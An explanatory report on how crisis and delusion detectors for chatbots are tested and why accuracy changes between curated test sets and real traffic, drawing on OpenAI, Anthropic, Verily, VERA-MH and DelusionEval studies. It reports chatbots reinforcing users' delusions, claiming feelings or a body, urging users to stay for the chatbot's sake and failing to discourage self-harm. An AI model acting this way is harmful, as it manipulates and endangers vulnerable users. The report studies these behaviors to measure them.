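If the two stages make unrelated errors, a second stage with 95% specificity on ordinary messages will also remove 95% of the first stage's false alarms. Multiplying the first stage's likelihood ratio of 95 by the second's ratio of 18 gives 1,710. This raises the initial odds of 1 to 1,999 to 1,710 to 1,999, which is the same 46% probability.

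But the two stages' errors are probably related. The second stage receives only messages that the first has already flagged as a possible crisis. Both may misclassify a despairing song lyric without quotation marks as a confession, especially if the developer trained them on labels from the same guidelines. If the second stage repeats every false alarm of the first, it still loses 10% of the true cases, so the combined system is worse than the first stage alone. The useful figure is therefore the second stage's specificity on the messages that the first stage flags.

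OpenAI has not published that figure for self-harm. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, it reports that Safety Reasoner has an F1 of 82.8% on a 2022 moderation dataset and 81.3% on ToxicChat, both public. Both datasets cover harmful content in general, and F1 depends on how common the positives are. According to the report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

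Human reviewers are more likely than a second model to make different errors from the first, because people can notice things that neither model handles well. OpenAI already uses human reviewers for Trusted Contact, the feature that alerts a friend or relative. But according to OpenAI's help pages, a conversation reaches them only if the system has already told the user that it may notify the contact, so they never see cases that the software missed.

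Their time is also limited. The two automated stages in the best row of the table would still leave about 927,000 flags per billion messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A provider in this position has to send its reviewers only the highest-scoring cases, which lowers sensitivity for the cases that might lead to an alert.

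### Tests made of hard conversations

Because the conversations are rare, OpenAI also tests its models before release on sets of difficult examples, which it calls offline evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Language models grade the new replies. The tests measure how the chatbot answers, and readers can easily mistake the scores for accuracy in use.

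The table shows how much the October 2025 version of GPT-5 improved on the August version in these tests, alongside two other measurements that OpenAI published at the same time. The clinicians compared the October version with an older model, GPT-4o.

| | Replies that met OpenAI's standard on the hard test | Fall in substandard replies on the hard test | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
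|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The way the hard tests were selected probably exaggerates some of the improvement on them. If two equally good models each failed on 10% of conversations, but not always the same ones, a test made entirely of the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's tests are less extreme, and the estimates from real traffic suggest that the October model was in fact better. But for psychosis and reliance, substandard replies fell clearly more on the hard test than in real traffic. On two older self-harm tests in the addendum, they fell by less than half.

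OpenAI states that error rates on these tests are not representative of average traffic. Some coverage omitted this qualification. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines but "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time". The 9% is the share of substandard replies on a test OpenAI had filled with conversations likely to go wrong, and a reply can be substandard for reasons other than a missing helpline.

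The scores are not stable either. The addendum gave the August model 50.7% on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the same model 68.8%. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. A reader who compared one model's score in the first document with another's in the second could mistake a change in the test for a difference between the models.

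Hard tests and live traffic can even give opposite results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October version of GPT-5 on the mental health test (88.3% against 94.4%), while early measurements on live users showed a slight improvement. Both results could be right, because the hard tests consist mostly of very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and few real conversations are like that. The live measurements also had wide error bars because they came from a small experiment. At a prevalence of 0.07%, an experiment needs about 143,000 users to include 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and only some of those will receive a poor reply.

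OpenAI has since changed the format of some tests. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a language model plays a difficult user and adapts to what the chatbot writes, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. These conversations develop more like real ones, but the simulated users are still adversarial, and OpenAI says it will investigate the differences between these results and those from live use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that its hard tests do not represent average traffic and adds that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, so a model cannot do well overall just by being cautious.

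Most of these tests provide little evidence about the safety classifiers, because OpenAI runs its standard tests on the model without the safeguards used in ChatGPT.

### What the clinicians agreed about

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for the October 2025 comparison. OpenAI reports that they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. They did not judge whether the user was psychotic, suicidal or too attached to the chatbot, so their agreement cannot support the prevalence estimates. OpenAI says that outside experts reviewed its definitions, but it does not report how often clinicians would agree that a particular message or user meets them. At a prevalence of 0.01%, disagreement over even one message in 10,000 would be as large as the estimate.

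## Crisis filters tested on written and selected messages

Because crises are rare in random traffic, most developers write test messages, have a language model write them, or pick them from places where crises are common. In doing so, they decide how many of the crises are explicit and how closely the harmless messages resemble a crisis, and measured accuracy depends heavily on both.

### A filter tested on 1,800 generated messages

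Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health technology company that employs most of them. The filter is a prompted language model that first checks whether a message shows a crisis and then assigns it one or more crisis types.

Language models wrote the 1,800 test messages. Half show a crisis, with 100 messages each for abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence toward others, and another 100 that mix several types. The other half are about topics such as appointments, insurance, lab results and diet. Spelling and grammar mistakes are about equally common in both halves, but the subject still reveals which messages show a crisis, because the listed harmless topics do not include grief, fiction, hyperbole or worry about a friend.

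About 91% of the crisis messages are explicit, such as "I want to kill myself". The other 80 are ambiguous, like one from a user who feels scared whenever a certain man is around. Two clinicians labeled all 1,800 messages and agreed with a kappa of 0.99. The experts who worked with Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues chose from seven labels and had a kappa of 0.55. The clinicians' near-perfect agreement means that the labels are reliable, but also that few messages are hard to judge.

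The filter missed nine of the 900 crises and raised seven false alarms. Even if all nine misses were ambiguous messages, it found 71 of the 80 ambiguous crises, or 89%.

Nelson and colleagues then used 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from Aegis, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. People wrote these messages, but not as real users of a chatbot. Half were crisis messages. The clinicians corrected 7% of the original labels. The table compares Verily's filter with two general-purpose filters on both sets.

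| | Generated messages: sensitivity | Generated messages: specificity | Aegis: sensitivity | Aegis: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The false-positive rate of Verily's filter rose eighteenfold, from 0.8% on the first set to 14.1% on the Aegis messages. The confidence interval for specificity on the first set, 98.4% to 99.6%, could not be used to predict this increase, because it reflects only the random variation expected among samples of the same kind of message. The rate most likely rose because the harmless Aegis messages are closer to the subject of suicide than questions about billing are. Some Aegis messages are also very long, which may have contributed.

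The results for OpenAI's filter changed even more, but in sensitivity, partly because Verily's set includes crises the filter was not built to detect. The filter found only 10% of the messages about neglect. But it also found only 67.5% of the generated messages about suicide, so the mix of crisis types cannot fully explain the change. NVIDIA's result on Aegis probably overstates how well its filter works, because the company trained the filter on messages from that dataset.

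The results by crisis type make the general-purpose filters look worse than they are. For example, Nelson and colleagues report 53.5% accuracy for NVIDIA's filter on suicide, but they count a flag on any other type of crisis as an error. Such flags make up 587 of the filter's 807 apparent false alarms.

Nelson and colleagues also project precision at lower prevalence. If 2% of messages were crises, Verily's filter would have a precision of 72% based on the first set and 12% based on the second. At 0.5%, the figures would be 38% and 3.4%. They conclude that the filter should not act without human review.

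At OpenAI's rate of 0.05% for suicidal messages, the two projections fall to about 6% and 0.35%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Verily's filter, which looks for eight kinds of crisis that together are more common than suicide risk alone. The filter is also meant for healthcare services, where more users are at risk. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental health chatbot, reports risk per person rather than per message. In that study, 13% of a general group of users and 20.5% of a group with clinical symptoms screened positive for suicide risk.

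### How the mix changes both error rates

As with the medical tests, neither specificity measured for Verily's filter is likely to hold in ordinary traffic, where the mix of harmless messages differs from that in either test. Estimating how the mix affects specificity requires separate error rates for easy and hard messages.

In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), a language model that labeled posts on the social network Bluesky tended to miss suicidal posts that were short, indirect or dependent on context. When it labeled posts for signs of mental illness more broadly, its false positives included awareness campaigns, metaphors, jokes and posts about other people.

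Take an invented classifier that detects 99% of explicit crises and 60% of indirect ones. It falsely flags 0.01% of messages that have nothing to do with distress and 10% of hard negatives. The developer's test set is 90% explicit among the crises, and half of its harmless messages are hard negatives. In traffic, 30% of crises are explicit and 0.5% of harmless messages are hard negatives. The overall rates are weighted averages:

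- sensitivity on the test set = 0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 60% = 95.1%
- sensitivity in traffic = 0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 60% = 71.7%
- false-positive rate on the test set = 0.50 × 0.01% + 0.50 × 10% = 5.0%
- false-positive rate in traffic = 0.995 × 0.01% + 0.005 × 10% = 0.06%

The table adds a second test set with the same crises but no hard negatives. The last row shows the precision each pair of rates implies if 0.05% of messages are crises.

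| | Test set, half hard negatives | Test set, no hard negatives | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.1% | 95.1% | 71.7% |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Precision at 0.05% prevalence | 0.9% | 83% | 37% |

The first test set would lead the developer to expect about 25 missed crises and 50,000 false alarms per million messages, but the real numbers would be about 140 and 600. The test therefore overstates sensitivity and understates precision. A provider might abandon this classifier because it expected fewer than one flag in 100 to be right, although more than a third would be. The second test set overstates precision, and Verily's generated messages resemble that set more closely.

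Hard negatives make up 0.5% of the harmless messages in traffic but still cause about 500 of the 600 false alarms, so precision depends heavily on how common they are. Precision would be 64% if their share were 0.1% and 15% if it were 2%. A developer can estimate this share by reading a random sample, since 20,000 messages would contain about 100 hard negatives. The share of crises that are indirect is much harder to estimate, because the developer first has to find the crises, and indirect ones are the easiest to overlook.

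Some test sets include hard negatives but do not score them as negatives. *Copewell* (2026) reports that a wellness chatbot's crisis detection had 100% recall (30 of 30 scenarios). Those scenarios included frustrated hyperbole meant to provoke false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have achieved the same score. The chatbot's performance on the hyperbole was 68%.

Reweighting also assumes that a message written for a test is as hard to classify as a real one of the same kind. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers gave OpenAI's health chatbot a written case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis message appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained no test results, and in none of 16 when it included normal results. The patient was equally ill in both versions.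 Sensitivity would have been 100% on a test set with only the shorter version and zero on one with only the longer version. A banner with a crisis line appeared in four of 14 further vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* that models performed markedly worse on dialogues of several turns, where the signs of risk emerge gradually. Verily's test messages all stand alone, so they don't measure performance on such dialogues.

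### One filter on a curated set and in full traffic

Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, tested one filter on both kinds of data. The filter screens messages that patients of a US telehealth company send to their clinicians. It uses a list of crisis terms to select messages, then scores each one with a simple statistical model.

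About a third of the 481 messages in the curated test set were crisis messages. To collect enough of them, the team included every message that patients sent in the seven days before a recorded crisis. Many of the non-crisis messages therefore came from patients who were about to have a crisis. In one such message, a patient describes no longer wanting anything and sensing a danger. The filter caught 99% of the crisis messages but correctly cleared only 12% of the non-crisis messages.

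In October 2022 the team ran the filter on 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% were crisis messages. The filter found about 97% of these, with a precision of 66%. At that prevalence, the sensitivity and specificity measured on the curated set imply a precision of 0.6%.

The paper's headline specificity for that month is 97.0%, but this appears to cover only the 9,795 messages that contained a crisis term. If it applied to all messages, precision would have been about 15%. The daily specificities, which range from 99.4% to 99.9%, are consistent with the reported precision of 66%.

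Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the kind and the number of non-crises. Their evidence is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen crisis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crisis, which was 0.82 on the curated set and 0.98 in October. When they removed non-crises from the October data until crises were as common as in the curated set, the AUC fell to 0.82. But removing non-crises at random should leave the AUC roughly unchanged. The fall suggests that the team removed mainly messages the filter had classified correctly, in which case the kind of non-crisis matters here, not the number.

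This study gives little support to the other half of the invented example, since sensitivity hardly changed. The team had set the threshold so low that the filter flagged almost anything resembling a crisis. A provider with far more messages and fewer reviewers could not review everything flagged at such a low threshold.

### Adjusting a prompt on 200 conversation segments

The problem remains when researchers select segments from real conversations. In one experiment, five clinical experts labeled a curated set of 200 segments from real conversations with a mental health chatbot. A language model then classified the segments with five prompts, each written to be more sensitive than the last. The share of cases it missed fell from 87% to zero, while false positives rose.

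The second most sensitive prompt found 98.9% of the cases, which is possible only if there were at least 87. At least 43% of the segments therefore showed a risk, and at most 113 segments did not. Even a prompt that raised no false alarms on 113 segments could have an actual false-positive rate of 2.6%, which would be unworkable in a general-purpose chatbot.

The experiment does show that the same model can miss most cases or none depending on how the prompt is worded, so a sensitivity figure for "a language model" means little without the prompt. The errors were mostly on segments that the clinicians disagreed about, so a developer who removes disputed examples to get clean labels will also remove many of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

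The choice of labeler can matter as much as the choice of prompt. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three LLM judges looked for crises in the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The judges were unanimous on 93% of the items, but if a developer took Claude's labels as the truth, GPT-5's sensitivity could be no higher than 66%, because it flagged only two-thirds as many items as Claude did.

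### Simulated users with assigned levels of risk

A developer can have a language model play the user instead of collecting conversations. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses simulated users to check how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the test's automated ratings with clinicians' ratings.

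Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, each with one of four levels of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and one of three disclosure styles, from guarded to open. Three language models each played every profile with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians rated each conversation for safety. Their ratings agreed fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect), and an LLM judge's ratings agreed with their consensus about as well (0.81).

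This is a designed spectrum, because the developers choose how many users of each kind there are, but the simulated users only partly followed the design. Clinicians who did not know the assigned levels gave the intended level of risk in 71.6% of their ratings, and most of the other ratings were lower than intended. They recognized the intended disclosure style in only 36.5%, about what they would get by guessing among three options. Guarded users are the hardest for a chatbot to recognize, and the test cannot measure how well a chatbot recognizes them if the simulated users are not reliably guarded. The clinicians also found the users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic. In particular, they noticed that the users repeated themselves, which Spring Health has since tried to correct.

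The chatbots rarely missed suicide risk in these conversations. According to the journal version of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians recorded a failure to flag risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. In 144, they recorded that the chatbot failed to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The chatbots may be good at detecting risk, or the simulated users may have made it obvious.

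Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a later, larger version of VERA-MH with 100 personas, of which 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. Groups of equal size help compare how a chatbot treats different users, but they don't reflect how common those users are. This version also provides few conversations for measuring false alarms. With the recommended two conversations per persona, a run includes only 20 with users who are not at risk. Even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 14%.

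Belli and colleagues warn against measuring accuracy by the test's detection rating alone. Bentley and colleagues want to repeat the validation on real conversations and on data with "less enriched" rates of suicide risk.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude's replies

Anthropic's December 2025 tests of Claude's replies show how much scores can vary with the kind of conversation. The tests used single messages that Anthropic generated, longer scenarios in which the user gradually reveals more, and real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button. A newer model continued the real conversations from the middle. The earlier replies came from older versions of Claude, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly.

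| Appropriate replies | Single messages with clear risk | Longer scenarios | Troubled real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models are within 1.5 percentage points of one another on clear single messages but up to 55 points apart on the real conversations. A developer who tested only the clear messages would have concluded that Opus 4.1 was almost as safe as its successors.

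The real conversations are not a random sample either. People who press a feedback button probably had an unusually good or bad experience, and Anthropic chose conversations in which users expressed some kind of struggle. Anthropic points out that the test measures whether a model can recover from an older model's replies, not how often conversations on Claude.ai go well.

Anthropic also generated ambiguous single messages, such as fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress. These are the closest equivalent to the hard cases and hard negatives in the invented example. However, the single-message scores it reports are for clearly risky requests and harmless ones.

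All of these tests ran without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai. They show the model's underlying tendencies, but users talk to it with those instructions in place, which can make an important difference. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model had become worse in some respects at replying to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed this.

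### Why developers still need written tests

A test set of written messages can include enough rare cases to compare different kinds of crisis message. Verily's set has 77 crisis messages with slang or masked language, such as "unalive" for suicide. At a prevalence of 0.05%, 20,000 random messages would contain about ten suicidal messages of any kind, too few to estimate separate detection rates for explicit and indirect ones.

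Privacy is another reason. Nelson and colleagues generated their messages because real ones are highly sensitive and hard to obtain. Outside researchers can rarely get a provider's conversations, but anyone can download and run VERA-MH. Belli and colleagues considered having people pretend to be users in crisis but decided against it because of the ethical questions and the cost. They estimate that testing one provider's chatbot with simulated users costs about $220.

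Developers can also run written tests before a product has any users, and can repeat them exactly. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes how this helped a team that had revised the safety rules for a mental health chatbot and the prompt that checks messages against them. After the revision, the system blocked 16% of a fixed set of borderline prompts, up from 6%. By changing one part at a time, the team found that the new rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 additional blocks and the reworded checking prompt caused the rest. In live traffic, a change in what users were writing could have produced the same increase, and the team would have struggled to separate the causes.

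However, when a test is repeated, developers can tune their systems to it. VERA-MH generates new conversations on every run, which makes the answers hard to memorize, but its 100 personas are public and stay the same. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could fit a chatbot to those personas, and its score would then rise even if it handled other users no better.

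## Delusion and dependency detectors moved to real conversations

Delusion reinforcement and dependency build up over many messages, so clear examples of them are harder to find than explicit statements about suicide. Researchers have generated examples with language models, used posts from Reddit and collected chat logs from people who were harmed. A detector's accuracy on one of these sources may not predict its accuracy on another.

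### Eight behaviors visible in a single reply

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft detect chatbot behaviors rather than harm itself, because harm depends on the user and builds up over time. They also chose behaviors because the provider can change how its chatbot behaves, and because annotators who work only with replies read less of what users have written about themselves.

In four of the eight behaviors, the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a body or to have lived a human life. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises to agree regardless of the evidence, or helps the user invade someone's privacy. The team chose these behaviors partly because annotators can recognize them in a single reply, so the list may omit others that matter as much. Researchers would have to follow users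 over time to learn how well the eight predict harm.

### Training on generated replies

For each of the eight behaviors, a language model wrote 700 single messages and 300 short conversations designed to provoke it. The team removed prompts that asked for role-play or creative writing and gave the rest to three chatbots. An LLM judge then checked every reply three times for each behavior, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 47,062 replies with 373,873 labels. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive, partly because each prompt was meant to provoke just one behavior.

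One person labeled 2,959 reply-behavior pairs from 644 replies, which the team selected to include enough positives. The judge agreed with 92.4% of these labels. The team used 70% of the replies to set thresholds and kept the rest, roughly 190, for the final test.

The team compared four detectors. The simplest is a linear model that uses an embedding, a list of numbers summarizing the reply's text. The second is a small neural network that uses the same embedding. The third is the LLM judge that labeled the training data. The fourth is the two-stage cascade mentioned earlier, which flags a reply only if both the linear model and the judge flag it.

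The table shows their accuracy on the held-out generated replies and their precision on two sets of real conversations.

| | Generated replies: recall | Generated replies: precision | Delusion-linked chats: precision | Replika excerpts: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 74% | 76% | 65.6% | 38.1% |
| Neural network | 71% | 80% | 67.9% | not reported |
| LLM judge | 78% | 80% | 88.4% | not reported |
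| Cascade | 76% | 86% | 96.6% | 76.3% |

The delusion-linked set contains 177 replies from the public part of the collection in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied people harmed by chatbot use. The Replika excerpts come from Reddit posts by users of Replika, a commercial companion chatbot.

Comparing detectors within a column is safer than comparing them across columns. The figures for generated replies and Replika are averages over behaviors, so a rare behavior counts as much as a common one. The figures for delusion-linked chats pool all flags, most of which concern claims of consciousness or emotions. The Replika estimates also have wide confidence intervals because the annotator checked only 100 flags.

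### Why precision fell on Replika

The outside datasets are enriched for positives to different degrees. The public delusion-linked set consists of examples and counterexamples of particular behaviors, so it contains many positives. Replika users chose which excerpts to post, probably because they found them striking, but not because the excerpts showed one of the eight behaviors. Precision would likely differ between the two sets even if the detectors worked equally well on both.

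Prevalence alone does not seem to explain the decline between the generated replies and Replika. If only prevalence had changed, the odds that a flag is correct would have fallen by the same factor for every detector. Instead, they fell about fivefold for the linear model, from 3.2 to 0.6, and about twofold for the cascade, from 6.1 to 3.2. The linear model appears to have lost more of its ability to separate cases from non-cases, although 100 checked flags are too few to be sure.

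Role-play is one likely cause, because companion chatbots often narrate their own actions between asterisks, such as hugging the user, and the linear model had seen little such language in training. The judge flagged 26.7% of Replika replies for claiming a physical body, far more than the trained models did. Narrated actions appeared in 77% of the replies the judge flagged and 25% of the rest.

It is unclear which detector was right. The labeling guidelines count a statement such as "my hand is on your back" as a claim to have a body. If a narrated hug also counts, the trained models missed many cases. If it is a shared fiction that the user understands, the judge raised many false alarms. Akpinar and colleagues say that more human labels are needed to decide. The flag rates show that Replika's language differs from the training data in a way that affects the detectors, but they do not directly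 explain why so many of the linear model's flags were wrong.

Leaving out fiction makes labels cleaner, but it may remove real cases. One person Moore and colleagues studied began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

### Flag rates in ordinary conversations

To approximate ordinary traffic, Akpinar and colleagues ran the detectors on 10,066 replies from whole English conversations, sampled at random from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table compares the share of these replies flagged for at least one behavior with the share in 6,237 replies from delusion-linked conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) picked those conversations by hand for the test set in *DelusionEval* because they showed harmful behavior.

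| | Linear model | Neural network | LLM judge | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion-linked conversations | 37.8% | 32.7% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| WildChat | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The last two WildChat figures are hard to reconcile. The cascade flags a behavior only when the judge also finds it, so it should not flag more replies than the judge alone. The judge's answers can vary between runs, but this is unlikely to have almost quadrupled the rate.

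The 1.5% also fits poorly with the rates for single behaviors. The cascade flagged each of the eight in at most 0.2% of WildChat replies, so the total could reach 1.5% only if nearly all eight were close to 0.2% and almost never occurred in the same reply. But in the delusion-linked conversations, the behaviors often occurred together. Swapping the figures for the judge and the cascade would remove both problems, but the paper does not mention the discrepancy, so the cascade's real rate remains uncertain.

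With either figure, precision is much harder to achieve in ordinary traffic. Suppose the cascade found every true case in WildChat and raised no false alarms. If it flagged 1.5% of replies, at most 47% of the linear model's flags would be correct, and if it flagged 0.4%, at most 13% would be. Akpinar and colleagues give examples of WildChat flags but don't estimate precision. In one example, the chatbot mentions that it used to have a Roblox account, which could be a false claim about itself or a line that a user had asked it to write.

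The linear model's false-positive rate still seems to be lower in WildChat than on the generated replies. If a third of the held-out labels were positive, its precision and recall there would imply a false-positive rate of about 12% per behavior. In WildChat, it flagged each behavior in at most about 2% of replies. The telehealth filter in the previous section showed the same pattern. The non-cases in this test set were probably harder than ordinary replies because they answered prompts designed to provoke one of the behaviors.

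The cascade also calls the judge less often when cases are rare. Its first stage sent 27% of the reply-behavior combinations in the held-out set to the judge, but only 2.9% of those in WildChat. However, the annotator checked only flagged replies in the outside datasets, so the detectors' recall on real conversations is unknown.

### A score trained on contrasting Reddit groups

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used real posts instead of generated replies. They trained and tested a classifier on 1,500 posts from Reddit communities where people describe experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and 1,500 from communities about subjects such as engineering and cooking. The classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles the first group. On the quarter of the posts held back for testing, it had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.88.

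If half of the test posts came from each group, the false-positive rate was:

0.88 × (1 − 0.94) / 0.94 = 0.056, or 5.6%

OpenAI estimates that psychosis or mania appears in one message in 10,000. At that prevalence, precision would then be about 0.2% if nothing else changed. Shimgekar and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.93. This implies a false-positive rate of about 2%, which would fit the other figures if about a quarter of the test posts were delusion-related. Even with that lower rate, precision at one case in 10,000 would be only about 0.4%.

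Other things would change, because this case-control design has few hard negatives. The comparison group excluded anyone who had posted in the mental health communities, so the classifier was trained on few people who, for example, write about a relative's psychosis or ask what a delusion is.

The classifier may have learned to recognize topics as well as delusions. Two annotators labeled 100 of the posts by hand, and their labels matched the source community in only 80% of cases. The classifier matched the source more closely, which suggests it picked up differences between the communities other than the one the annotators were looking for. Some of the communities are about depersonalization, a feeling of being detached from oneself, which people can describe without holding any false belief. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect the topics these communities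 prefer.

These weaknesses matter less here because the team used the score to compare simulated conversations, not to screen users. A language model imitated individual Reddit users, based on five posts from each, and exchanged 34 turns with each of three chatbots. The average score rose over the conversation for simulated users based on the first group, and stayed level or fell for the others. This comparison does not require the score to be precise at low prevalence, but the score must measure the same thing throughout a conversation. In a separate check on conversation turns, the score agreed with human ratings 76% of the time.

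The team also tried giving the chatbot the user's current score before each reply, and the upward trend reversed. They suggest that deployed systems could do the same. In ordinary traffic, nearly all high scores would be false alarms, but that may be tolerable if the only consequence is a slightly more cautious reply.

### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues collected real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, instead of simulating conversations. Some participants answered a survey the team advertised publicly and through word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, or were referred by journalists who had investigated their cases. The team excluded logs with no apparent signs of delusion, so the study contains only positive cases.

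The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the team had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label each one for behaviors such as the chatbot endorsing a delusion or the user expressing suicidal thoughts. The model received each message with the three before it and returned a score from 0 to 10. The team counted scores above a cut-off as positive.

For messages in which the chatbot endorses a delusion, this annotator had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.82 against the majority view of three human raters. The raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.60). For delusional messages from users, precision was 0.67 and recall was 0.80, and the raters' kappa was 0.53.

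Each of these estimates rests on 20 messages. For the chatbot's messages, the annotator had nine true positives, three false positives, two false negatives and six true negatives. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95% for precision and from 48% to 98% for recall.

For each behavior, the team chose ten messages at random and ten that the annotator had marked as positive. Across all 28 behaviors, precision was 61% on the whole validation set but 39% on the random half. Recall was 96% on the whole set and 76% on the random half, because adding messages the annotator had flagged adds no misses. Even the random messages came from people with delusions, so they do not show how the annotator would perform on ordinary users.

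Validation samples can also make a detector look worse than it is. In the 20-message validation sample for suicidal thoughts, the annotator wrongly flagged 2 of 12 non-cases, a specificity of 83%. At that rate, it would have raised about 30,000 false alarms across the roughly 181,000 user messages in the logs. It flagged only 81 messages, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 69, a precision of 85%.

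Messages confirmed to contain suicidal thoughts made up about 0.04% of user messages, so 12 false alarms correspond to a specificity above 99.99%. Specificity this high is evidently achievable on real conversations when the definition covers only explicit, current intent and the cut-off is high. However, the annotator was not meant to find indirect statements, and the researchers did not search the unflagged messages for explicit ones it had missed. For violent thoughts, with the same cut-off, they confirmed 82 of 133 flags (62%).

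Moore and colleagues suggest using their annotator only for broad statistics, or to select messages for people to check. They do not recommend using their categories to tell delusional conversations from others.

Errors in the labels can affect broad statistics too. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the labels to model how delusional messages from the user and the chatbot influence later ones. The annotator had labeled 28.6% of the chatbot's messages and 15.3% of the users' as delusional. The strongest influence over time in the model was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. This may be a real effect, but the annotator reads each message with the three before it. If a delusional context makes the annotator more likely to mislabel the next message, its errors will come in runs that look like influence.

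### How selection changed the results for the same chatbot

*DelusionEval* uses the logs of 18 of these people to test newer chatbots. The researchers cut the logs into excerpts of up to 20 messages. Eight researchers read the candidate excerpts and kept those that clearly showed a target behavior. The team then gave each chatbot the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had an LLM judge score the chatbot's reply.

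GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies in the excerpts. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o again, the judge found delusional behavior in 50% of its new replies, compared with 86% of the originals. The researchers describe this difference as expected because they had selected conversations in which the original replies were bad, as with OpenAI's hard tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot had improved.

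Cutting the excerpts short made some behaviors look less common. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm was 30.0% with the short history and 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. So although a test can exaggerate a behavior by selecting the worst moments, it can also understate it by leaving out the long conversation that preceded them.

The judge may also have changed. *DelusionEval* gives an accuracy of 77.9% and a kappa of 0.566 for its scoring method, the same figures that Moore and colleagues obtained with Gemini 3 Flash. But *DelusionEval* used GPT-5.1 as the judge, and the same prompt and cut-offs may not give the same accuracy with a different model.

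### Signs of dependency in companion chats

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of dependency in conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They removed 41 of the 155 transcripts because they consisted only of role-play, which left 114 from 110 people. A detector on a companion app would have to handle such transcripts too, either by classifying them correctly or by recognizing them as role-play and setting them aside.

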